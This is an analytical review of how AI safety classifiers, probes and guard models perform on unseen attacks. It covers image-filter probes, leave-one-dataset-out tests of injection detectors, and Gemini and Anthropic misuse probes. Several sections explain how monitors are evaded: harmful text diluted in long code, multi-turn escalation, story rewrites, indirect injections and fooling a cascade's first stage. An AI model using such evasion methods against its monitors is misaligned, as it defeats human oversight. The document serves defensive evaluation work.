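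Comparing generators requires labels for the images, because the prompt alone doesn't determine what an image shows. Leng and colleagues gave 1,184 prompts intended to elicit unsafe images to two diffusion models and five multimodal language models, and had each model make ten images per prompt. They labelled the resulting 82,880 images with the Moderation API, a filter they chose because it agreed with human labels more often than the alternatives. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, the filter flagged 28% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 61% of those from Janus Pro, a multimodal model.

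Much of this difference came from how well the generators interpreted the prompts. For 50 crude and convoluted prompts from the forum 4chan, 80% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, showing illegible text or meaningless patches, while Janus Pro produced no damaged images. The filter labelled 99.4% of the damaged images as safe, which is usually correct because they show nothing recognisable. When Leng and colleagues translated the long prompts into Chinese, the filter flagged no images from either diffusion model.

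A first-tier test that counted every image from an unsafe prompt as harmful would therefore record most of these damaged images as misses. The filter would then seem to improve when the operator switched to a more capable generator, even if the filter had not changed. The opposite mistake is also possible, even when the filter's average agreement with human labels is high. If a filter agrees with people on 95% of one generator's images and 80% of another's, a difference in the share of flagged images may come from the filter rather than the images. A fair comparison needs human labels for a sample of images from each generator.

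### Five generators and eight prompt settings

A filter can also act before the image exists. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, present a detector that works like an activation probe on the image generator. At each step, many generators calculate one response with the user's prompt and one without it, and use the difference to push the image towards the prompt. The detector, CSTI, reads the same difference inside the network:

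D = H(with prompt) − H(without prompt)

H stands for the activations at one layer. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, CSTI calculates two values for each channel of D: the mean, which shows the direction of the prompt's effect, and the root mean square, which shows its size. It then compresses the results to 128 numbers and applies a linear classifier. If the score is above the threshold, generation stops at step 15, which saves 61–72% of the time needed for a full image.

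Li, Wu and colleagues tested CSTI on five generators, each with six collections of prompts for nudity and two for violence, or 40 settings in all. The table shows recall for some of these settings, in per cent at an FPR of 5%. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are methods for writing prompts that evade safeguards, and I2P is a general collection of inappropriate prompts. The averages cover all eight prompt collections and give nudity and violence equal weight.

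| Generator | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | MMA-Diffusion, nudity | I2P, violence | CSTI, average | Best rival, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 83.1 | 94.9 | 90.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100.0 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 94.8 | 87.1 |
| SDXL | 100.0 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 83.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 98.6 | 78.4 | 85.7 | 92.4 | 77.6 |
| Z-Image | 99.0 | 92.9 | 91.7 | 95.8 | 79.8 |

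CSTI had the highest recall in 37 of the 40 settings. For each kind of harm, it was trained on 144 ordinary examples of the unwanted content and 256 harmless prompts, with no attacks. Within one kind of harm, each row therefore shows how the same detector performs on different unseen attacks and prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, its recall was 98.6% for Ring-A-Bell and 78.4% for MMA-Diffusion.

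Li, Wu and colleagues fitted a new detector for every generator, so the results down each column correspond to the diagonal of a transfer matrix. These results show that the method works on five generators, but not that a detector fitted to one would work on another. The 78.4% means that this attack is harder to detect in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, even for a detector fitted to that model.

Direct transfer is often impossible because the layers of different generators have different sizes. However, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 share an architecture, so a developer could fit CSTI to the older version and run it unchanged on the newer one. This first-tier test would show whether an update to the generator makes a new detector necessary. A filter that reads only the prompt doesn't depend on layer sizes, and one text classifier in the study has exactly the same results for all five generators.

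Li, Wu and colleagues set each threshold in the grid on the test's own 300 harmless prompts, so that every method had an FPR of 5%. In a separate experiment, they fixed the threshold beforehand on 200 other harmless prompts, aiming for an FPR of at most 7.5%. The full version of CSTI had an average FPR of 4.2%, but versions that used only one of its three steps averaged between 10.4% and 15.9%. This way of setting the threshold guarantees the target only if both sets of harmless prompts come from the same distribution, so the rates above 7.5% suggest that the distributions differed.

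Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are a harder test of false alarms. On 1,600 such prompts, CSTI flagged 5.27% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.25% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while the text classifier flagged 38.43%. But CSTI and the other trainable methods, unlike the text classifier, had first been adapted to 200 examples from the same collection, so these prompts were no longer an unseen distribution for those methods.

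## Prompt-attack classifiers tested on datasets and attacks left out of training

Attacks on image generators are mostly meant to obtain a picture that the safeguards would block, but attacks on language models have several aims, and a classifier that has learned to catch one kind may miss the others. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, distinguish three main kinds. Jailbreaks are meant to get past a model's safety restrictions, prompt injections to override the instructions of the application in which the model runs, and system-prompt extraction to make the model reveal its hidden instructions.

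A prompt injection is direct if the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect if the attacker places it in material the model will process for someone else, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. An indirect injection may look harmless by itself, so a classifier that detects dangerous topics may not flag it. For example, a request to forward a file would be ordinary if the user made it, and is an attack only because it comes from a stranger's email. The risk is greatest for agents, which are language models that use tools and act on a user's behalf.

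### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers on 18 public datasets that cover all these attacks. The datasets contain 105,000 prompts, 47% of them labelled malicious, which here includes plain harmful requests as well as attacks. The main classifier is a probe on the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. Fomin tested it first with random splits, then with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, which holds out one whole dataset for testing in each round. He merged two datasets because they share a format and a goal, which left 17 rounds.

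A random split puts items from every dataset in both the training and the test data, so a classifier can do well by recognising the dataset. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for these 11 the dataset determines the label. Mosscap, for example, consists of attempts to extract a password, and every item includes the same system prompt telling the model to keep the password secret. A classifier that flags this system prompt would catch every attack in Mosscap without learning how people try to extract passwords. It would also flag innocent questions to the same assistant, but Mosscap contains no such questions to reveal the error.

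The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset from the same activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. He then compared random splits with LODO for probes on four language models.

| Model that the probe reads | AUROC, random split | AUROC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
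| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The random split overstated AUROC by about 8 points for the two larger models and by 15 to 17 points for the two smaller ones. These figures pool the predictions from all 17 rounds, so they compare harmful items scored by one probe with harmless items scored by another. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in scale between the probes. The best threshold for the Llama probe ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the dataset. But individual probes also ranked items poorly on some datasets. On BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections, a single probe scored all the items and had an AUROC of only 0.655.

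Fomin also compared the Llama probe's accuracy on each of six datasets, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, with and without data from the same dataset in its training set.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
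| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The probe in the third column was trained on other items from the dataset it was tested on, so it serves as a matched control. The gaps of 1 to 25 points therefore come mainly from the datasets being unfamiliar rather than difficult, although the two columns use different samples from each dataset.

The kind of error depends on the dataset. Mosscap contains only attacks, so its gap of 20 points is a loss of recall. Enron contains only harmless business emails, so its gap is a rise in FPR, from 0.8% to 17.4%. LODO thus combines the second and third tiers, and an average over all datasets doesn't show which of the two causes the drop in performance.

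Jayavibhav has the largest gap even though half its prompts are harmless, so a classifier could not label them correctly just by recognising the dataset. The gap may be because datasets draw the line between malicious and harmless prompts in different places, in which case a classifier could learn a dataset's rules only from that dataset's examples.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out what such classifiers rely on, Fomin trained another version on the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE turns a model's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The SAE for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time.

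The classifier gives every feature a weight. Fomin compared each weight in the full classifier with the weights that the same feature received when he left out one dataset at a time:

retention = the smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets), over every dataset i

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and 0.4 when Mosscap is left out of training, its retention is at most 0.2. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, because its value as evidence then depends on a particular dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. The limit is a matter of choice, and the share would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

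A feature with low retention may still detect attacks. Mosscap supplies almost all the examples of password extraction, so a feature that detects password extraction would also lose its weight without Mosscap. Fomin attributes six of the shortcut features to Mosscap, and some of them may detect password extraction.

The shortcuts don't explain the gap either. When Fomin removed all 14, AUROC under LODO changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features replaced them, and he does not claim that they cause the gap. He also removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of malicious emails, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the attack arrives through a tool, and by 1.75 points overall. The activations that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer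 can't simply delete the ones that identify a dataset. None of the seven remedies he tested improved overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

### What existing guards catch

The original abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that three existing guards detect only 7% to 37% of indirect attacks. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier for injections and jailbreaks, LlamaGuard is a guard model for harmful content, and the third is Llama-3.1-8B instructed to judge whether a prompt is safe. The last column of the table shows how many indirect attacks Fomin's probe caught under LODO when he set its threshold to give the same FPR.

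| Guard | FPR | Recall on indirect attacks | Recall of Fomin's probe at the same FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |

In the introduction to the revised paper, Fomin claims that probes do better than all three guards on indirect attacks at the same false positive rate, but PromptGuard 2 caught almost twice as many of these attacks as the probe. The probe's low recall is probably due in part to a very strict threshold.

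LlamaGuard's weakness is unsurprising, since its developers trained it to recognise harmful content in conversations. It caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests. The judge's result depends heavily on its instructions. On a smaller set of prompts, its recall ranged from 11% to 93% across four instructions. When told to act as a security analyst, the model reached 93% but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. That instruction would have ranked first in a test that contained only attacks.

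### Asking the model to classify before the probe reads it

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, look for a way to make probes work better on unfamiliar datasets with little extra computation. They add a short text after the user's message, such as an instruction to begin the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this text. The system then removes the text from the model's working memory so that it doesn't affect the reply.

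They tested probes on three models with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation on 13 collections of jailbreaks, injections and ordinary chat, using up to 2,000 prompts from each. Nine collections contain malicious prompts, and AUROC measures how well the probe ranked these above a common pool of harmless ones. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with no added text.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
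|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify it by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

AUROC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama, it rose from about 81 to 91 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The meaningless labels A and B worked almost as well as the real ones, so David and Fomin conclude that the act of classifying matters more for ranking than the criterion. They acknowledge that the result for length on Llama doesn't fit this conclusion well.

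The gain of "up to about 4 points" is the best result from several texts and three models, so a developer who picks one text in advance should expect less. Choosing the text by its score on the left-out datasets would be the kind of leak Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn about. Averages can also hide large losses. Asking Llama to read the message carefully barely changed the mean but lowered AUROC on Mosscap from 83 to 63. David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the gap between random splits and LODO.

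### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

When developers don't disclose a guard model's training data, outsiders can't be sure that a public dataset was left out of it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) therefore tested ten guards on 145 prompts he wrote himself, as well as 1,300 from public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, and Young concludes that it generalises best. He suggests that the public prompts may have been in the guards' training data (contamination), which would explain the drops in accuracy.

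The two sets are hard to compare because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through would score worse on the new prompts even if its recall stayed the same. Young gives each guard's recall on all the harmful prompts together, from which one can calculate a range for its recall on each set. The exact figure depends on how many of the ten harmless new prompts the guard classified correctly.

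| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public (calculated) | Recall, new (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy was 26 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, but its recall was about equally low on both. Granite's recall also hardly changed, at around 50%. Granite handled only 65.7% of the harmless prompts correctly, and in 11.1% of its responses it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, so the small gap between its results on public and new prompts is a poor reason to choose it.

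Recall fell by roughly 40 points or more for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, far more than the margin of error, which Young puts at about 8 points with only 145 new prompts. Contamination is a plausible cause, since one of the public collections consists of jailbreaks that circulated in 2022 and 2023. But Young says he cannot prove it, and at least three other explanations fit.

First, the topics and style changed along with the attacks. Most of the harmful public prompts are jailbreaks written to free a model from its rules, and the rest are blunt requests, such as asking for a phishing email. Many of the new prompts present a request as corporate security testing or academic research. A guard may have learned to recognise jailbreaks in general without training on these particular ones. Public availability also didn't make prompts easy. Across all the guards, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the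 categories of JailbreakBench, which contains the blunt requests, but over 50% on both public collections of jailbreaks.

The labels are another possible cause. The new prompts include a customer's request for a late refund because her grandmother has died, and a question about which household chemicals never to mix. Many people would consider both legitimate. Young reports a miss rate of 87.8% for the "boundary cases" that include the chemicals question, so he must have labelled most of them as harmful. A guard that lets them through may be correctly applying a different policy. The annotators' close agreement on the labels shows only that they applied the same rules.

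Young wrote the prompts himself and acknowledges that he may have favoured attacks he expected to succeed. The gap might have been much smaller with 145 prompts written by someone else.

Fomin's results show that a classifier can lose up to 25 points on an unfamiliar dataset even if it hasn't trained on any of the baseline test items. To test for contamination, a developer could write new prompts with the same topics, techniques and proportion of harmless items as a public collection. A classifier that recognised only the published prompts would do worse on the new ones. Ideally, several people who hadn't seen the classifier's results would write the new prompts.

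### How much "unseen" can mean

Nayan and colleagues got a far better result on unseen attacks with AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a system prompt. When they left whole attack families out of its training data, it caught 99.98% of those attacks on average, with no false alarms.

The study's main tests use four attack methods. One repeatedly paraphrases its requests, another optimises their wording on a substitute model, a third trains an attacking agent, and the fourth mutates existing prompts. All four have the same goal and tend to produce many similar queries, which AdvGuard is designed to detect. It links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session. A classifier then analyses the arrangement and strength of these links without using the queries' text.

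In a test on multi-turn conversations, the part of AdvGuard that checks queries one by one caught 69% of the attacks, and adding the analysis of links between queries raised this to 100%. Rewording the queries therefore changes little of what this detector relies on. An extraction attack that needs only one query, or that spreads its queries over many accounts, would be a much harder test, but the study excludes attacks that use several accounts.

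King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held out more varied attacks in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 sessions of an AI agent, including its conversation and its system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or contact a server). They grouped the attacks into seven families, such as stealing credentials and exhausting the computer's resources, and held out one family at a time.

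They also left out harmless sessions from the same hosts as the attacks. Otherwise, a detector could separate unfamiliar attacks from familiar harmless sessions by recognising the host. Across four types of detector, the best of each type had an AUROC of 0.810 to 0.922 on the unseen families. The best overall was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that used only the system calls.

King and colleagues also tested the detectors on familiar attack families with a different model and different software running the agent. TabPFN's score fell to 0.662, and they traced the failure to a single feature, the number of file paths in the temporary folder. The original agent software always wrote files there, but this number was zero in 57% of the new sessions. Three detectors of other types still scored between 0.842 and 0.998, so the new sessions were not generally harder to classify.

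*The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* (2026) reports that a model's own refusals also transfer poorly between attack families. The study trained models to resist one of three automated jailbreak methods (PAIR, Crescendo or AutoDAN). Within three rounds of attack and retraining, the success rate of the attacks used in training fell to safe levels, but attacks from other families still succeeded at double-digit percentage rates. The paper proposes that a model's documentation should list the attack families its developers hardened it against. The same list would be useful for a classifier.

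### Judging the distance between attack families

The names of two attack families don't reliably show how different the attacks are. A developer can list each family's goal, technique, number of messages and route to the model, such as the chat or a document, then check which of these differences affect what the classifier measures. AdvGuard's families differ mainly in technique, which barely affects its link analysis.

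A more direct method is to measure how much training on one group helps with another. Fomin did this by leaving whole categories, as well as single datasets, out of training. The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy.

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
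| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The harmful-request category contains two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Leaving both out of training lowered performance by 26.5 points more than leaving out one, so the two are similar and a test that leaves out only one is fairly easy. Even so, when only the tested dataset was left out, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but just 42.8% of HarmBench.

Training on some indirect-injection datasets helped very little with the others. Accuracy on LLMail was 9.9 points higher when the other two datasets in its category were left out of training. The jailbreak result is harder to interpret because some of the mixed datasets outside the jailbreak category also contain jailbreaks, so similar attacks may have remained in the training data.

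Comparing embeddings or activations takes less compute, and in Fomin's data AdvBench and HarmBench are more similar to each other than to other datasets. But the relevant distance also depends on the model the classifier is built on. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. A developer who moves a probe to another model therefore has to measure the distances between attack families again.

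## Gemini's misuse probes tested on long and multi-turn inputs

Fomin's probes use the activations at a single token at the end of the user's message. A probe can also score every token of the input, but it needs a rule for combining thousands of scores into one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, shows that this rule largely determines whether a probe still works on inputs far longer than its training examples. The researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google used their findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

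### From many token scores to one

Suppose a probe scores each harmless token −1 and each of the ten tokens in a harmful passage 4, and flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. In a 30-token prompt, the average is (10 × 4 − 20 × 1)/30 = 0.67, so the probe flags it. If the user hides the same passage in 900,000 tokens of program code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses it.

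The maximum is 4 in both cases, so a probe that uses it catches both. But a single harmless token that scores 4 will also trigger it. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000.

The table shows the combined score under five rules. The last column is for a long harmless prompt in which one stray token scores 4.

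| Rule | Harmful, 30 tokens | Harmful, 900,000 tokens | Harmless, 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Attention | 3.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Highest average of ten neighbouring tokens | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

The exponential moving average at each token is half the token's score plus half the previous average. This smooths the scores so little that one stray token still causes a false alarm. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. The example assumes 100 times more weight for tokens that score 4, which is enough in a short prompt but not in the long one, where the harmful passage has a total weight of 1,000 against almost 900,000 for the code. Only the ten-token average classifies all three prompts correctly.

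The new probes in the Gemini study build on three of these rules: the maximum, attention and the ten-token average. Each probe first passes every token's activations through a small neural network, which produces a new list of numbers y for each token. A MultiMax probe then has several "heads", each with its own list of weights v. Each head takes its highest score anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds up these maxima:

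score = max(v₁·y) + max(v₂·y) + … + max(v_H·y)

The researchers chose a different design for most of their later experiments. This "rolling" probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. They found a third design with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that uses both the highest and the lowest values in the prompt.

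Other studies suggest that taking the maximum works well only if the rest of the probe suits it. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared the maximum with the average for detecting false statements made up by language models. On raw activations, the maximum did worse in nine of twelve settings. When a small network processed each token first, it did better in all twelve. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes to the last token and then scored every token with them. Taking the maximum lowered the AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. Averaging did not lower it when the task was to classify the sentiment of reviews, perhaps because sentiment is spread over the whole text.

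### The training data and the test distributions

The training set contains only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers left out long inputs because training on them is expensive. They tested the probes on these distributions:

| Distribution | Harmless inputs | Harmful inputs | Form seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Ordinary coding requests | Attack requests of under 10,000 tokens, labelled by security experts | Yes |
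| Long | Coding requests with whole code repositories added, over 900,000 tokens on average | Attack requests before, after or between repositories | No |
| Multi-turn | Conversations about security that stay legitimate | Conversations that start innocently and become malicious | Yes |
| Red teaming | None | Attack requests rewritten as stories | No |

The short, long and multi-turn inputs belong in the third tier because they differ in topic, length or conversation form. The short test is not a pure baseline, because its harmless requests come from a different Google product than the training traffic. The multi-turn test is only partly new, because the training data included 41 conversations. It could also count as a second-tier test, because gradual escalation is a known way to get past a classifier that judges one message at a time.

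Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. This test belongs in the second tier, where the request stays the same but its wording changes to escape detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a story, and another model checked that the story still worked as an attack. The second model compared Gemini's reply to the story with the reply that a version without safety training gave to the original request. The attack counted only if Gemini's reply was at least as harmful. Without this check, a rewrite that removed the harm would look like a successful evasion.

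The researchers call this test adaptive, but the final version gives the attacking model one attempt and no feedback. An earlier version gave it ten attempts and told it after each whether it had fooled the monitor. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt independently. If a first attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent ones have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of at least one success, so repeated attempts are a strong attack even without feedback. AlphaEvolve later improved the attacking model's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

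### How the thresholds were set

For each probe, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They chose the threshold by the same measure and froze it for all the tests. The validation data consist of short attacks and short harmless requests unrelated to coding, so the rule amounts to minimising:

(50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate)/55

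The researchers weight one extra percentage point in the false alarm rate as heavily as ten extra points in the miss rate (100% minus recall), because real attacks are rare.

The researchers first used a weight of 1 for misses, then changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. With the original weight, the rolling probe flagged 0.4% of long harmless prompts and missed 70% of the red-teaming attacks. With the final weight, it flagged 1.2% of those prompts and missed 42% of the attacks.

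### Error rates by distribution

The table gives false positive rates and miss rates in per cent. The prompted classifiers are Gemini models with instructions to judge the input.

| Classifier | FPR: short, long, multi-turn | Missed: short, long, multi-turn | Missed: red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1, 0.5, 8.2 | 13.7, 99.1, 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0, 13.6, 75.4 | 11.4, 1.7, 5.4 | 14.2 |
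| Attention probe | 0.3, 0.0, 3.3 | 10.0, 87.9, 35.9 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3, 7.8, 3.3 | 15.3, 0.4, 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Rolling probe | 0.7, 1.2, 11.5 | 8.6, 3.0, 26.3 | 42.5 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1, 1.7, 6.6 | 9.7, 4.8, 32.1 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3, 0.7, 19.7 | 8.6, 6.1, 13.5 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2, 0.2, 13.1 | 16.0, 13.4, 20.9 | 33.9 |

The results on long inputs follow the pattern of the invented example. The averaging probe misses almost every attack, while the moving-average probe catches nearly all of them but raises 13 times as many false alarms as on short prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* claims that attention probes flag too many long inputs, but in its results they raise no false alarms and miss 87.9% of attacks.

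The rolling probe missed fewer attacks on long inputs than on short ones. Some of a probe's hits on long inputs may come from the surrounding code instead of the attack, because the maximum score can rise but not fall as a prompt gets longer. This is a serious problem for a MultiMax probe with 20 heads, which caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The rolling probe flagged only 1.2% of those harmless prompts, so the surrounding code can explain little of its success.

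The rolling probe does worse on multi-turn conversations than on short prompts. Its miss rate is about 18 percentage points higher, and it raises more false alarms. The false positive rates are imprecise because they seem to come from only 61 conversations (each rate matches a whole number out of 61). The rolling probe's 11.5% would be seven false positives, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 22%.

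The researchers also combine the error rates into one weighted test error, which is 2.64% for the rolling probe, 3.53% for the attention probe and 2.04% for Flash. One variant of the rolling probe has an error of 2.50%, which is worse than both Flash and Pro, although the researchers state that it outperforms all the language models. The published totals match a weight of 2 for misses instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the study's rates give about 4.2% for the rolling probe and 3.1% for Flash, which widens Flash's lead. The probes' main advantage is cost, which the researchers estimate is less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's.

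A cascade can combine the two, with the probe classifying inputs that it scores very high or very low and passing the rest to Flash. The researchers report that this gives a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They plotted cost against error on the test data, so the lowest error on the curve is probably somewhat optimistic, and the confidence intervals overlap. They give only the overall error, so it is unclear whether Flash corrects the probe's mistakes on multi-turn attacks. If an averaging probe confidently classifies a long attack as harmless, the cascade would not pass it to Flash.

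### What the architecture fixed and what it didn't

The new architectures largely solved the problem with long inputs. Trained without long examples, the rolling probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, compared with 87.9% for the attention probe. The low miss rate shows that the activations still contained the evidence, so most of the earlier failure must have come from how the older probes combined the scores.

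Adding code both dilutes the attack and lengthens the input, so the test does not fully separate these two effects. *LongGuard* (2026) describes a way to separate them for guard models. One test surrounds a short harmful text with neutral material. A control instead repeats the harmful text until it reaches the same length, so errors on the control must come from length rather than dilution.

More varied training data also solved the problem. An attention probe trained on long inputs missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training it cost 22 times as much. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of samples in the sets used for the other probes, so the comparison with those probes is approximate.

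In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) tested MultiMax independently. They hid personal information in documents of up to 2,048 tokens and trained probes to find it. A probe on the averaged activations was 72% accurate, while MultiMax classified all 100 test documents correctly. The probes used different layers of the model, which may explain part of the difference. The training documents were as long as the test documents, so the result supports the way MultiMax combines scores but does not show that it generalises to longer inputs.

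No architecture solved the other two problems. The rolling probe's miss rate was about ten points lower than the attention probe's on multi-turn attacks, but only one point lower on red teaming. The linear probe with a moving average missed far fewer of both, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* concludes that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. The study shows the effect of additional data for long inputs, but not for multi-turn conversations. Measuring that would require training the same probe with and without the 41 examples, and ideally with several thousand.

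The long inputs were not entirely unseen either. No probe in the table was trained on them, but AlphaEvolve used some of them to score its candidates. The researchers developed the other new designs to fix failures on long inputs, and chose the rolling probe after comparing test results. A new set of long prompts from another source would be a stricter test.

An ordinary test, with training and test data from the same distribution, would have favoured the attention probe. On public datasets of this kind, it had the highest median AUROC, at 0.983, slightly ahead of the rolling probe's 0.979. The choice of probe can also depend on the amount of training data. Wu and Wei (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that, on one 32-billion-parameter model, a simple last-token probe was better at classifying statements as true or false when there were fewer than about 9,100 labelled examples.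 Above that number, a probe that scores every token was better.

### Anthropic's test of cheap monitors

The moving-average probe comes from a 2025 study of unfamiliar attacks, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. In it, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and altered them with transformations such as ciphers, translations and jailbreak templates.

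The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 dangerous biology questions, altered by familiar and held-out transformations, and another 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked other classifiers and obtained harmful answers. This is largely a second-tier test, but the results combine familiar and held-out transformations, so they can't be used to calculate a generalisation gap. The harmless prompts included many that merely sound dangerous, which makes false alarms more likely than in ordinary traffic.

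The study measures performance by log-space AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against FPR, with the FPR on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas on an ordinary scale it would count a tenth as much. For example, if one classifier has a recall of 50% in the lower range and 90% in the upper, and another has 80% and 82%, their average recalls are 70% and 81% on the logarithmic scale, but about 86% and 82% on an ordinary scale. The ordinary scale would wrongly make the first classifier appear better for a system that can tolerate few false alarms.

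The results are relative to separate classifiers built from smaller language models:

| Method | Performance on the test |
|---|---|
| Probe, average | Worse than a model with 0.6% of the main model's computing cost |
| Probe, highest moving average | Between models with 2% and 9% of the cost |
| Probe after an added question about harm | Between models with 2% and 9% of the cost |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | About equal to a model with 25% of the cost |

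The averaging probe also did badly in this test, and Cunningham and colleagues likewise attribute its weakness on long inputs to dilution. They do not report results by length, so their test could not have shown the false alarms that the moving average later caused on long inputs in the Gemini study.

Performance on familiar data again predicted test performance poorly. The classifiers with only a few retrained layers had a much higher validation loss than fully trained models that did equally well on the test. Using the moving-average probe or the single retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade reduced computation more than tenfold with little loss of performance. But the people who wrote the attacks had no access to these classifiers, and an attacker who learned to fool the first stage would avoid the second as well.

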